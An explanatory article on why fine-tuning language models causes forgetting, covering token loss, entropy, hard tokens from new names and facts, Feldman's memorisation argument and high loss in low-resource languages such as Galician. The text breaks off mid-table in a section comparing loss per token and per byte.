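# Learning new facts without losing old ones in fine-tuning: why hard tokens cannot simply be suppressed

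## Token loss, fine-tuning and forgetting

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. They or their customers often then fine-tune it, which means training it again on a smaller set of texts to make it better at a particular job, such as answering questions about a company's products or writing in Galician. Fine-tuning regularly makes the model worse at things it could do before, even as it improves at the new job. Researchers call this decline forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in neural networks in 1989, before large language models existed.

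Forgetting is a particular problem when the new material barely appeared in pretraining, such as facts about unfamiliar people or a language with little text online. Explaining why requires a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single bytes. According to *COMS 4705*, Columbia University's course on natural language processing, common words usually have their own entry in the model's vocabulary, while uncommon words are split into several pieces, in extreme cases into characters or bytes. Even "jumps" may be split into "jump" and "s", an example from the tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025).

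The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

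Token loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Its unit is the nat. If the sentence above really continues with "all", the loss is 0.82 nats; if it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. Some round values:

| Probability of the correct token | Token loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 |

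Every tenfold fall in a token's probability adds 2.3 nats to its loss. A hard token is a training token that has high loss because the model gives it low probability, before or during fine-tuning.

The last column shows the same information on another scale, perplexity. The perplexity of a single token is 1/p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so a perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For a longer text, Jurafsky and Martin define perplexity as the inverse of the text's probability, normalised by the number of tokens. They warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

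Entropy, unlike loss, does not depend on which token turns out to be correct. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and is calculated as H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), the sum of each token's probability times minus its logarithm. The unit is bits for logarithms to base 2 and nats for natural logarithms (Pecina and Helcl, 2025, *Statistical Methods in Natural Language Processing*). In the four-word example, the entropy is 1.21 nats whichever word follows, not far below the maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely words.

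A token can have high loss even when the entropy of the model's prediction is low. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns high probability to "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron". Suppose the model gives 0.98 to "ball" and 0.001 to each of twenty other tokens, including the one that begins "truncated". The loss is 6.9 nats and the entropy is only 0.16. If the model spread its probability evenly over a thousand tokens, the loss and the entropy would both be 6.9 nats. Loss alone therefore does not distinguish a model that puts most of its probability on a different token from one that favours no token, and much of the disagreement over hard tokens is about this difference.

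### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a pretrained model on fixed example texts written by people or a stronger model. As in pretraining, the objective is to lower the loss on the next token. At each position the model receives the example's preceding tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. When the examples consist of prompts and responses, the loss usually covers only the response tokens.

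Training proceeds in small steps. A program takes a batch of examples, often 16 or 32, runs the model on them and averages the token losses. It then computes the gradient of that average, which gives the direction in which to move each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) so that the loss falls. Finally it moves them:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

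The learning rate sets the size of the step. Too high a rate overshoots, and too low a rate takes too long (Tsvetkov, 2022, lecture slides). The values in use are tiny. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best rate between 0.000005 and 0.0001 for most of the methods they compared, and made up to five passes through the training data.

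Tokens can contribute very different amounts to the average loss, even though each has the same weight. In a batch of ten tokens, for example, the model might give nine correct tokens a probability of 0.9 and the tenth a probability of 0.001. The nine easy tokens then have a loss of 0.11 nats each and the hard one has a loss of 6.9, so the average is 0.79 nats, and the hard token accounts for 88 per cent of it. Diao and colleagues regard this uniform weighting as a defect of SFT because it trains the model to fit every token regardless of what the model already expected and how confidently.

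### Measuring forgetting

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. Outputs can also change for the better, so a narrower definition is more useful here. In this section, forgetting means that the model gets worse, after fine-tuning, at things it could do or answer before. Researchers measure forgetting in several ways, and the choice of measure affects their results.

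The most direct measure is the loss itself. Prashant and colleagues define the old-task loss as the average loss on held-out examples of the tasks that pretraining covered. Forgetting in one training step is the rise in that loss across the step, and the rises add up to the total for the run. If the old-task loss goes from 2.0 to 2.3 nats, the model now gives the correct tokens about 26 per cent less probability than before, taking the geometric mean. This measure suits mathematical analysis, and the same group uses it for their theory. For their experiments they turn to scores on four public tests:

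- MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on knowledge and reasoning in 57 areas, including medicine and law.
- HellaSwag tests common sense by offering several endings to a short passage, of which one is plausible.
- WinoGrande tests common sense with sentences in which the model must work out which of two candidates fits a gap.
- IFEval tests whether longer written answers comply with instructions, for instance about format.

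They subtract the score before fine-tuning from the score after it and average the differences across the four tests. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses the same kind of average with the sign reversed, measuring the mean drop on tasks other than the target.

Loss on the old tasks can rise for some time before any multiple-choice score falls, because a score changes only when a different option ranks highest.

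In one experiment, Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, neither model could have known the facts beforehand. Both still scored above 50 per cent before training, because the test of the new facts is multiple-choice and some answers are easier to guess than others.

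| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| New facts, before → after (%) | 53.5 → 83.5 | 52.8 → 83.3 |
| Change on MMLU (points) | −19.6 | −3.6 |
| Change on HellaSwag | −7.3 | −10.4 |
| Change on WinoGrande | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Change on IFEval | −9.4 | −21.7 |
| Mean change on the four tests | −9.6 | −9.0 |

Both models gained about 30 points on the new facts and lost an average of about nine on the old tests. Qwen3-4B lost most on the knowledge test, and Llama-3-8B on IFEval, the instruction-following test. Qwen3-4B's IFEval answers also shrank from an average of 1,721 characters to 572 after training, and Prashant and colleagues suspect that part of the drop in its score reflects a weaker ability to write long answers when asked. The invented biographies may have taught the model to be brief as well as teaching it the facts.

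Averages also hide losses within a single test. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it, and correct the count for guessing. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on 1,000 four-option questions both before and after training, but 100 answers have gone from right to wrong and another 100 from wrong to right. If the model guesses at random when it does not know the answer, 200 wrong answers imply about 67 lucky guesses, and about 13 of those would turn wrong by chance. The remaining 87 questions, or 8.7 per cent of the test, count as forgetting.

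A wrong answer, though, does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues stress that their measure may reflect a failure to retrieve knowledge the model still has, and they describe models specialised in programming that answer an ordinary history question and then continue with code. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tries to separate lost knowledge from failure to retrieve it, using an artificial language. Fine-tuning drops some of the language's grammar rules, and the experimenters then test how often the model still produces those rules and whether it can still interpret them in text it reads. The paper distinguishes a fast change in behaviour from a slower drift in the model's internal representations.

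Comparing results requires distinguishing the loss of general skills, such as reasoning or following instructions, from the loss of particular facts. The four-test average mainly measures skills, although MMLU mixes skills with knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied facts in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Before training, they asked a model each question using several different prompts. They classed a fact as known if the model answered correctly every time, and unknown if it never did. They kept some known facts out of the training data and tested the model on them as training went on.

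A small Qwen model trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts reached 93 per cent accuracy on held-out known facts, then lost about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed stable. This comparison links the decline to the new facts rather than to fine-tuning itself, which a before-and-after MMLU score could not have done. However, it does not measure whether the model still reasons or follows instructions as well as before.

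### Acquiring and retaining

The simplest way to reduce forgetting is to change the model less, but the model then usually learns less too. Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the invented authors, using the largest learning rate that kept average forgetting below two points on their validation tests. The mean decline on the four old tests shrank from 9.6 points to 1.5, but accuracy on the new facts fell from 83.5 per cent to 65.8. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity trade-off, between keeping old knowledge and learning something new.

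Marek and colleagues fine-tuned small models that knew English until each reached the same loss on Spanish text, and found that lower learning rates did less harm to the models' English. The number of steps needed rose in inverse proportion to the learning rate, so halving the rate roughly doubled the training. At very low rates, the benefit levelled off while the number of steps kept growing.

They also dispute that the trade-off is inherent, arguing that it depends on whether the model has spare capacity and whether the training includes anything that holds the old predictions in place. They compared two models, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and during fine-tuning they penalised changes in the models' predictions on text the models had generated. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one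 could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. These models had a few million parameters, while the models people use have billions, so larger models may run out of capacity at a different point. Still, their argument is reason to think that some forgetting is avoidable, provided that something in the training represents the old material.

Replay means mixing some of the original training data into the fine-tuning data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. According to *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), replay helps even when the original data makes up only a small fraction of the mixture.

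Most people who fine-tune a model, however, do not have its original training data. Pretraining collections are enormous, and for most modern models they are partly or wholly proprietary. When Marek and colleagues worked with Meta's Llama 3.2, they had to use the pretraining data of a different model. But the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data is public, so Jupiter-N's developers could mix part of that data back in. Text that the model generates itself can replace the missing data, but producing it takes extra computation, and the protection depends on how well the text covers what the model knew.

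Without the old data, a developer has only the model and the new text to work with, so several recent methods look for the cause of forgetting in the new text. Prashant and colleagues report that these methods all identify high-loss tokens or sequences as the main drivers of forgetting. The proposed remedy is to suppress hard tokens, either by removing them from the training loss (masking) or by giving them less weight (down-weighting). Suppression requires no old data and only a small change to the training program.

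## What makes a token hard, and why new names are

Suppression acts on low-probability tokens regardless of why their probability is low. A surname that is new to the model and a typo can have the same loss, but a developer wants the model to learn only the surname.

A token is hard if its loss exceeds a threshold, and where to set that threshold is a convention. A threshold of c nats corresponds to a probability of e^−c, so at c = 4.6 the hard tokens are those with a probability under 1 per cent. Whether a token is hard also depends on the model, the preceding text and the stage of training, since fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens it trains on. *MIXSD* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, fixes the stage by scoring the training responses with the model as it was before fine-tuning. The average of those token losses measures how far a dataset is from what the model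 would have written itself.

### Four causes of high loss

| Cause | Example of a hard token | What the model favoured |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The surname of an author the model has never met | Other surnames |
| Unfamiliar wording | "truncated" in "truncated icosahedron", for a football | "ball" |
| Contradiction | The name of a minister who took office after pretraining | The previous minister's name |
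| Error in the data | A birthplace that someone copied from the wrong line of a list | The true birthplace, or no particular place |

If the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 nats in all four cases. Token loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token in the training text, which is treated as correct even when the text is wrong. A rule that uses only the loss therefore can't distinguish the minister's name from the copying error.

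Unfamiliar wording can make tokens hard, but it is the easiest cause to remove. *MIXSD* points out that people or other systems usually write the training responses, so even a simple fact may be written with phrasing, formatting or reasoning steps that the model would rarely produce. A developer can reword the response and keep its content, but any surname the model doesn't know will still be unfamiliar.

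Diao and colleagues use entropy to separate contradictions from new information. They call a token a "confident conflict" if it has low probability and low entropy, which means the model is confident of some other token. But the tokens that met this description were mostly specific entities such as "Jayden" and "modpacks", rare technical terms and noise. The high-entropy tokens were mainly abstract verbs, such as "depends" and "vary", general nouns and the connecting words of an argument. The evidence is word clouds rather than counts, but it suggests that sorting tokens by entropy groups many new names with errors and contradictions.

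Another approach is to test the model before training, as Kaplan and colleagues did to find unknown facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used ten prompts per question with Google's PaLM 2-S, and recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. When asked where Benedict is located, the model gave Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County, so they class the fact as unknown. When asked what Scott McGrew does, the model gave film director and actor as top answers, but the correct answer, journalist, appeared among the samples, so they class the fact as weakly known. In their data, 36 per cent of the facts were unknown and 17 per cent weakly known.

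The word "journalist" could thus be a hard token even though the model has some knowledge of the fact. The boundary is also blurred, because 160 samples can miss a rare answer. If the samples were independent and the right answer had a 1 per cent chance each time, all 160 would miss it about one time in five. Questioning the model also doesn't reveal errors in the training data. If the model never answers "Hubbard County", that is no evidence about whether Benedict is really there, and the developer would have to check an outside source, such as a gazetteer.

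### Where the loss falls in a new name

Prashant and colleagues give new names as one of their main examples of hard tokens that a model has to learn. For example, a training prompt might ask for an introduction to the novelist who wrote *The Salt Ledger*, a fictional Tobin Halvorsby, with a response that begins "Tobin Halvorsby was born in Paramaribo". The table shows the probabilities a model might assign to the response's tokens before fine-tuning. The probabilities and the division into tokens are illustrative.

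| Token | Probability | Loss (nats) | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tob | 0.0005 | 7.6 | Thousands of other first names |
| in | 0.3 | 1.2 | "ias" |
| Halv | 0.001 | 6.9 | Thousands of other surnames |
| ors | 0.8 | 0.2 | "ers" |
| by | 0.01 | 4.6 | "en" |
| was | 0.5 | 0.7 | "is" |
| born | 0.3 | 1.2 | "a" |
| in | 0.9 | 0.1 | "on" |
| Par | 0.002 | 6.2 | Hundreds of other towns |
| amar | 0.5 | 0.7 | "ma" |
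| ibo | 0.99 | 0.01 | Almost none |

Four of the sentence's eleven tokens account for 86 per cent of its total loss of 29.5 nats. Three of the four ("Tob", "Halv" and "Par") come where the text specifies one person or place out of many. After "Paramar", English spelling and geography leave only one likely ending, so the last token adds almost no loss. A model with no knowledge of the novelist can still have learned to spell Paramaribo, the capital of Suriname, during pretraining.

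The ending "by" is hard for a different reason. Halvorsen is a common Norwegian surname, so the model might give "en" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest evenly over "by" and nine other endings. The loss on "by" is then 4.6 nats, while the entropy is only 0.56. This fits Diao and colleagues' description of a confident conflict, yet the training text contradicts nothing the model had learned about Tobin Halvorsby. The model had learned only that "Halvors" usually ends in "en". Within a few letters of an unusual surname, the model can therefore make both uncertain and confidently wrong predictions.

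The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their losses add. The five tokens of the name have a joint probability of about one in 830 million, which is a loss of 20.5 nats. Most of this loss disappears if the prompt supplies the name. If the prompt asks where Tobin Halvorsby was born and the response is just "Paramaribo", the name adds nothing to the loss because it is outside the response, and the birthplace adds 6.9 nats. If the response repeats the name first, the model can copy it from the prompt. At a probability of 0.99 per token, the five tokens would add only 0.05 nats.

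A name in the prompt still affects what the model learns, because the model has to connect it to the birthplace. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarise earlier work on how this happens. An early layer combines the name's tokens into one internal representation at the position of the last one. Later layers use that representation to look up stored information about the person, and a final step selects the part that answers the question. The first token of the answer is the main test of whether the lookup works, which fits the high loss on "Par" in the example.

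The invented authors in the previous section's experiments involve both situations. They come from a dataset introduced in *TOFU* (2024), for which GPT-4 wrote questions and answers from a few attributes of each author, such as birthplace and gender. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) divides the questions into those that ask for an author's full name and those that ask about other matters, such as birthplace or occupation. Only the name questions require the model to produce a name that is not in the question. A developer who wants a chatbot to answer questions about named customers may therefore face fewer hard tokens than one who wants it to recall the customers' names.

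### Why an arbitrary fact cannot be inferred

A model can often work out a token it has never seen in a particular context. For example, it can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, or form the plural of a new noun. But it cannot work out where Tobin Halvorsby was born, because no rule links the name to the town.

The cost of that ignorance can be calculated. Suppose there are 1,000 possible birthplaces, all equally likely as far as anyone could tell from the name and the pretraining data. If the model gives town i the probability qᵢ, its expected loss on the birthplace is

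expected loss = −(1/1000) Σ ln qᵢ ≥ ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats

The inequality holds because the probabilities add up to at most 1, and the average of their logarithms is highest when they are all equal. A model that gives every town a probability of 0.001 reaches the minimum expected loss, and favouring some towns raises it. If the model puts half its probability on ten famous cities and half on the other 990 towns, its expected loss rises to 7.5 nats, because the lower loss on the few authors born in the ten cities doesn't make up for the higher loss on everyone else.

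Real birthplaces are not equally likely, and names carry hints about them. If half of all authors came from those ten cities, the same predictions would have an expected loss of 5.3 nats. The lowest possible expected loss is the entropy of the true distribution, given everything the model can infer from the context. The name Halvorsby is misleading because it suggests Scandinavia, so a well-informed guesser would probably give Paramaribo less than one chance in a thousand.

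Zucchet and colleagues call this minimum the "no knowledge baseline", and observed it in training. They trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace and university. No attribute could be derived from any other. The model quickly learned how common each value was, and its loss fell to the baseline. The loss stayed there for a period roughly proportional to the number of people in the data, until the model began to link individuals to their own attributes. The long plateau shows that learning about birthplaces in general did not help the model predict any particular person's birthplace.

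In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study the errors a model makes after pretraining. They define arbitrary facts as answers drawn at random, independently for each question, so knowing one answer doesn't help with another. Their example is a person's birthday, for which one date is correct and 364 are wrong. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

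Their theorem relates the error rate to the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a model trained only by prediction should get about 20 per cent or more of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts terms for the number of wrong answers, the size of the sample and how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. The first two terms together subtract about one percentage point with a billion training examples and twelve with a million. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had earlier contrasted arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as arithmetic, for which they found no statistical reason for such errors.

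Halvorsby's birthplace is arbitrary in this sense, but the spelling of "Paramaribo" is not to a model that has read about Suriname. The model can predict the birthplace itself only if the fact was in its training data or is in the prompt.

### How often a model must meet a fact

Hardness is a matter of degree, because most facts are neither absent from the pretraining data nor very common in it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how accuracy on quiz questions depends on the number of pretraining documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000.

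Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by looking at human answers to a second set of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents. However, they had the relevant text in front of them, so this shows that the questions were easy to understand but doesn't show how easy the answers were to remember.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, removed every document they had counted for a sample of questions, and trained it again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents and hardly changed on those that had lost few, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway. The second model also had 30 per cent less training, which made it slightly worse overall, but that would not explain why accuracy fell more on questions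 that had lost more documents.

The document counts are rough. In a manual check of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. Of ten counted documents, therefore, perhaps only three or four state the fact.

More recent work finds the same pattern in other models. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate when more than 50 pretraining documents supported the answer as when one to five did. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare knowledge. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. They used a single family of models and assumed that only size would change, so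 their forecast is weak evidence about models trained by newer methods.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. Someone may be famous under one name and obscure under another, so *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often an entity appears in the pretraining data under any name, and how often it appears under the name used in the question. In the open model Pythia-12B, accuracy rose with both counts, but the overall count mattered more. An unfamiliar name for a well-known person may therefore be hard to produce even though the model can answer questions about that person. *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned and forgot during pretraining. Its model was more accurate when both entities appeared explicitly in the training text, and the paper suggests that when a fact first appears may also matter.

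All these studies measure correct answers rather than token loss. A wrong answer shows that the model ranked another continuation higher, but not by how much, as the case of the journalist illustrates. Still, fine-tuning on rare facts generally involves harder tokens than fine-tuning on common ones, and models learn unknown facts more slowly.

### Feldman's case for memorising rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, shows why ignorance of rare facts can do serious harm when there are many of them, even if each one hardly matters. He studies classification, such as labelling photographs, where a learner sees n labelled examples and must then label new ones.

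By his definition, a learner has memorised an example's label if it gives that label when the example is in the training data, but is unlikely to when the same data lacks that one example. The difference in probability measures how strongly the learner has memorised the label. A model that answers "Paramaribo" only after training on Halvorsby's biography has therefore memorised the birthplace.

The argument rests on several assumptions:

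- The data consists of many small groups, such as photographs of one species of bird from one angle, and every member of a group has the same label.
- The learner does not know in advance how common each group is, though it may know the general pattern of frequencies.
- For many groups, the learner cannot predict the label well from the other groups.
- What the learner does with one example carries over to the rest of its group.
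- The test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

A group that appears exactly once in the training data may be so rare that it will never appear again, in which case memorising its label is useless. Or it may have a frequency of around 1/n, in which case one appearance is expected and it could well appear in the test. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner that ignores all such examples avoids storing useless outliers but also loses the useful examples.

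Feldman's theorem gives the price:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ is the average frequency of groups that appeared exactly once in the training data. He works out a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, where a group's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank (a Zipf distribution, which word frequencies roughly follow). About 17 per cent of the examples, or 8,500, are the only one from their group. These groups have an average frequency of 0.47/50,000, so together they make up about 8 per cent of the test data. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses at random on these groups gets nine in ten wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to a lowest possible error of 15 per cent.

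The test error added by ignoring single examples depends on the shape of the distribution, not on rarity alone. If half the probability belonged to common groups and the other half to groups with a frequency of around 1/n², the training data would still contain many single examples, but almost none of them would matter in the test, so ignoring them would add very little error.

Where limiting memorisation causes a high loss of accuracy, the loss is also uneven. Feldman compares two populations with the same 5,000 groups, one supplying 50,000 examples and the other 10,000. A learner that can memorise labels only halfway loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on the larger population and 3.5 on the smaller.

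The theorem extends to data with errors, which is relevant to the fourth cause of hard tokens. Memorising a label is still the best policy as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, although the expected benefit shrinks as errors become more common. The exception is a mislabelled example from a well-represented group, because the other examples reveal the mistake. By this reasoning, a model should discount a text that places Dante's birth in Milan, but it has no basis for discounting one that places Halvorsby's in Paramaribo. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when errors are frequent, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

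The analogy with fine-tuning is loose in several ways. Each of Feldman's groups has one label, whereas a language model predicts a sequence of tokens, many of which have several acceptable continuations. Generalising from one example to the rest of its group is also harder in language. A model may learn to reproduce "Tobin Halvorsby was born in Paramaribo" word for word but be unable to use that fact when asked which novelists come from Suriname.

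The assumption about the test can understate or overstate the value of learning the names. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a company's product names probably expects users to ask about them, so the facts matter even more than a single appearance would suggest. If the developer wants only the documents' style, the names may never come up again, and learning them has little value.

The largest difference is that in Feldman's basic model, where all the labels are correct, memorising one label never makes another prediction worse, so the best learner memorises everything. A language model stores its facts in shared parameters, so learning where Halvorsby was born may change its answers about other people. Feldman's theorem does not account for this interference.

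## Why text in a low-resource language has high loss

The sentence about Tobin Halvorsby is ordinary English except for a few hard tokens. In a language that makes up very little of a model's training data, even the words for "and" and "the" can be hard to predict.

Pretraining data is very uneven across languages. English makes up about 44 per cent of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, while Nepali makes up 0.05 per cent and Igbo, a major language of Nigeria, 0.0007 per cent (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*). The archive therefore has more than 60,000 times as much English as Igbo.

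Prashant and colleagues chose Galician as a test case, using a translated set of instructions and answers. Galician, spoken in north-west Spain, shares a medieval ancestor with Portuguese and has been in contact with Spanish for centuries. A model trained on little Galician has therefore usually been trained on a lot of text that resembles it.

### A Galician sentence beside its neighbours

Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights ("All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights") begins as follows in the version published by the Xunta de Galicia, the regional government. Bold marks the words where Spanish would continue differently.

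> Todos **os** seres humanos nacen libres e **iguais** en **dignidade** **e** **dereitos**

| Galician | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| os | los | os |
| nacen | nacen | nascem |
| libres | libres | livres |
| iguais | iguales | iguais |
| en | en | em |
| dignidade | dignidad | dignidade |
| e (before "dereitos") | y | e |
| dereitos | derechos | direitos |

The remaining four words are the same in all three languages. A model trained on plenty of Spanish and Portuguese has therefore seen all twelve words except "dereitos". The other eleven are difficult because the model assigns a low probability to their appearing together.

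A simplified calculation separates these two sources of loss. Treat the model's prediction as a weighted average of what it would predict in each language:

p(token) = Σ P(language, given the text so far) × p(token, given that language and the text so far)

Suppose that after "dignidade e" the model gives a weight of 0.7 to Spanish, 0.2 to Galician and 0.1 to Portuguese, and that within each language it gives the word for "rights" a probability of 0.5. The Spanish "derechos" then has a probability of 0.35 and the Galician "dereitos" only 0.10. The loss on "dereitos" is 2.3 nats, of which 1.6 come from uncertainty about the language and 0.7 from uncertainty about the word. A model that had learned Galician well would have little uncertainty about the language by then, because the earlier words "os" and "nacen" rule out Spanish and Portuguese respectively.

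Spelling adds loss even when the model has learned a closely related word. Galician has "xente" (people) and "xanela" (window) where Portuguese has "gente" and "janela". The correspondence is regular, but until a model learns it, it gives the first letter of such a word a low probability.

Inflection and word order also affect loss. Later in Article 1, the Xunta's version has "débense comportar" (should behave), with the pronoun "se" attached to the first verb. Spanish has "deben comportarse", with the pronoun on the second verb, as does the Galician version from the Deputación da Coruña, a provincial government. High loss on "débense" may therefore reflect a choice between two acceptable Galician wordings, as well as ignorance of the grammar.

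### When a related language helps and when it interferes

Models sometimes drift into a better-known language. *Der Effizienz- und Intelligenzbegriff in der Lexikographie und kuenstlichen Intelligenz* (2024) reports that ChatGPT, when asked to write dictionary entries in Galician, produced passages mostly in Portuguese and partly in Spanish.

The strongest models have since improved. Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, had models translate a Soviet comedy into Galician, which they describe as subject to strong interference from Spanish. A native speaker assessed GPT-5.2's translations of the film's best-known lines. The recurring errors were misunderstandings of the Russian, which the model also made when translating into English. However, developers often fine-tune much smaller models themselves.

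A model can also learn a language faster if it has already been trained on a close relative. Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on languages of Vanuatu. With one hour of training data, the word error rate was 33 per cent in Bislama, a creole with largely English vocabulary, and 69 per cent in Nafsan, an Austronesian language. With ten hours, the rates were 20 and 48 per cent. Xiao and colleagues think the likely reason for the difference between the languages is Bislama's similarity to English.

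*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found more English interference in German and Spanish output than in Greek or Pashto. Similarity to English is one possible cause, but the paper also points to the amount of translated text in the training data.

*Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician* (2024) compared two models and found slightly fewer errors of form in the one built on an English-only base than in the one built on a multilingual base. This is weak evidence of interference from related languages, since the comparison used only 60 samples per model. A related language could both help and interfere if it lowers the loss on shared words and raises it where the languages differ.

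### How a tokenizer splits unfamiliar words

Developers usually build a tokenizer by byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, and merges it into a new unit. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often more than 100,000 units. If the sample is mostly English, most merges produce pieces of English words. The tokenizer then has to build words in a low-resource language from short pieces, many of which come from other languages.

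The average number of tokens per word is called fertility. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured it on translations of the same sentences:

| Tokenizer | English | French | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.69 |
| OpenAI o200k | 1.22 | 1.44 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 2.89 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.25 | 1.71 | 2.93 |

Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't explain its high figures. The differences between tokenizers suggest that vocabulary choice matters more than anything inherent in the language. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found the same with Bengali, which needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5's. Well-resourced languages are affected too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports 1.60 to 1.71 tokens per word for Spanish, Portuguese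 and French with Llama 3.2's tokenizer, but only 1.18 to 1.27 with tokenizers made for each language.

*Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) provides indirect evidence about Galician. It measures how many of the boundaries between meaningful parts of a word, such as a stem and its plural ending, are also boundaries between tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer splits at 40 per cent of these boundaries in Galician and 14 per cent in Spanish, probably because its vocabulary contains more whole Spanish words.

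In *The Token Tax* (2025), which covers ten models and 16 African languages, higher fertility (more tokens per word) was associated with lower accuracy, though the association was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons. Languages that a tokenizer splits heavily also tend to have little training text, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the lower accuracy comes from the splitting.

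### Loss per token and loss per byte

Splitting a word spreads its loss over several tokens. Suppose a tokenizer has a single token for the Spanish "derechos" but splits the Galician "dereitos" into "der", "eit" and "os". With illustrative losses:

| | derechos | dereitos |
|---|---|---|
| Token losses (nats) | 5.0 | 3.0, 2.8, 1.2 |
| Loss per token | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Loss per word | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Loss per byte (8 bytes each) | 0.63 | 0.88 |
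| Tokens above a threshold of 4.6 nats | 1 | 0 |

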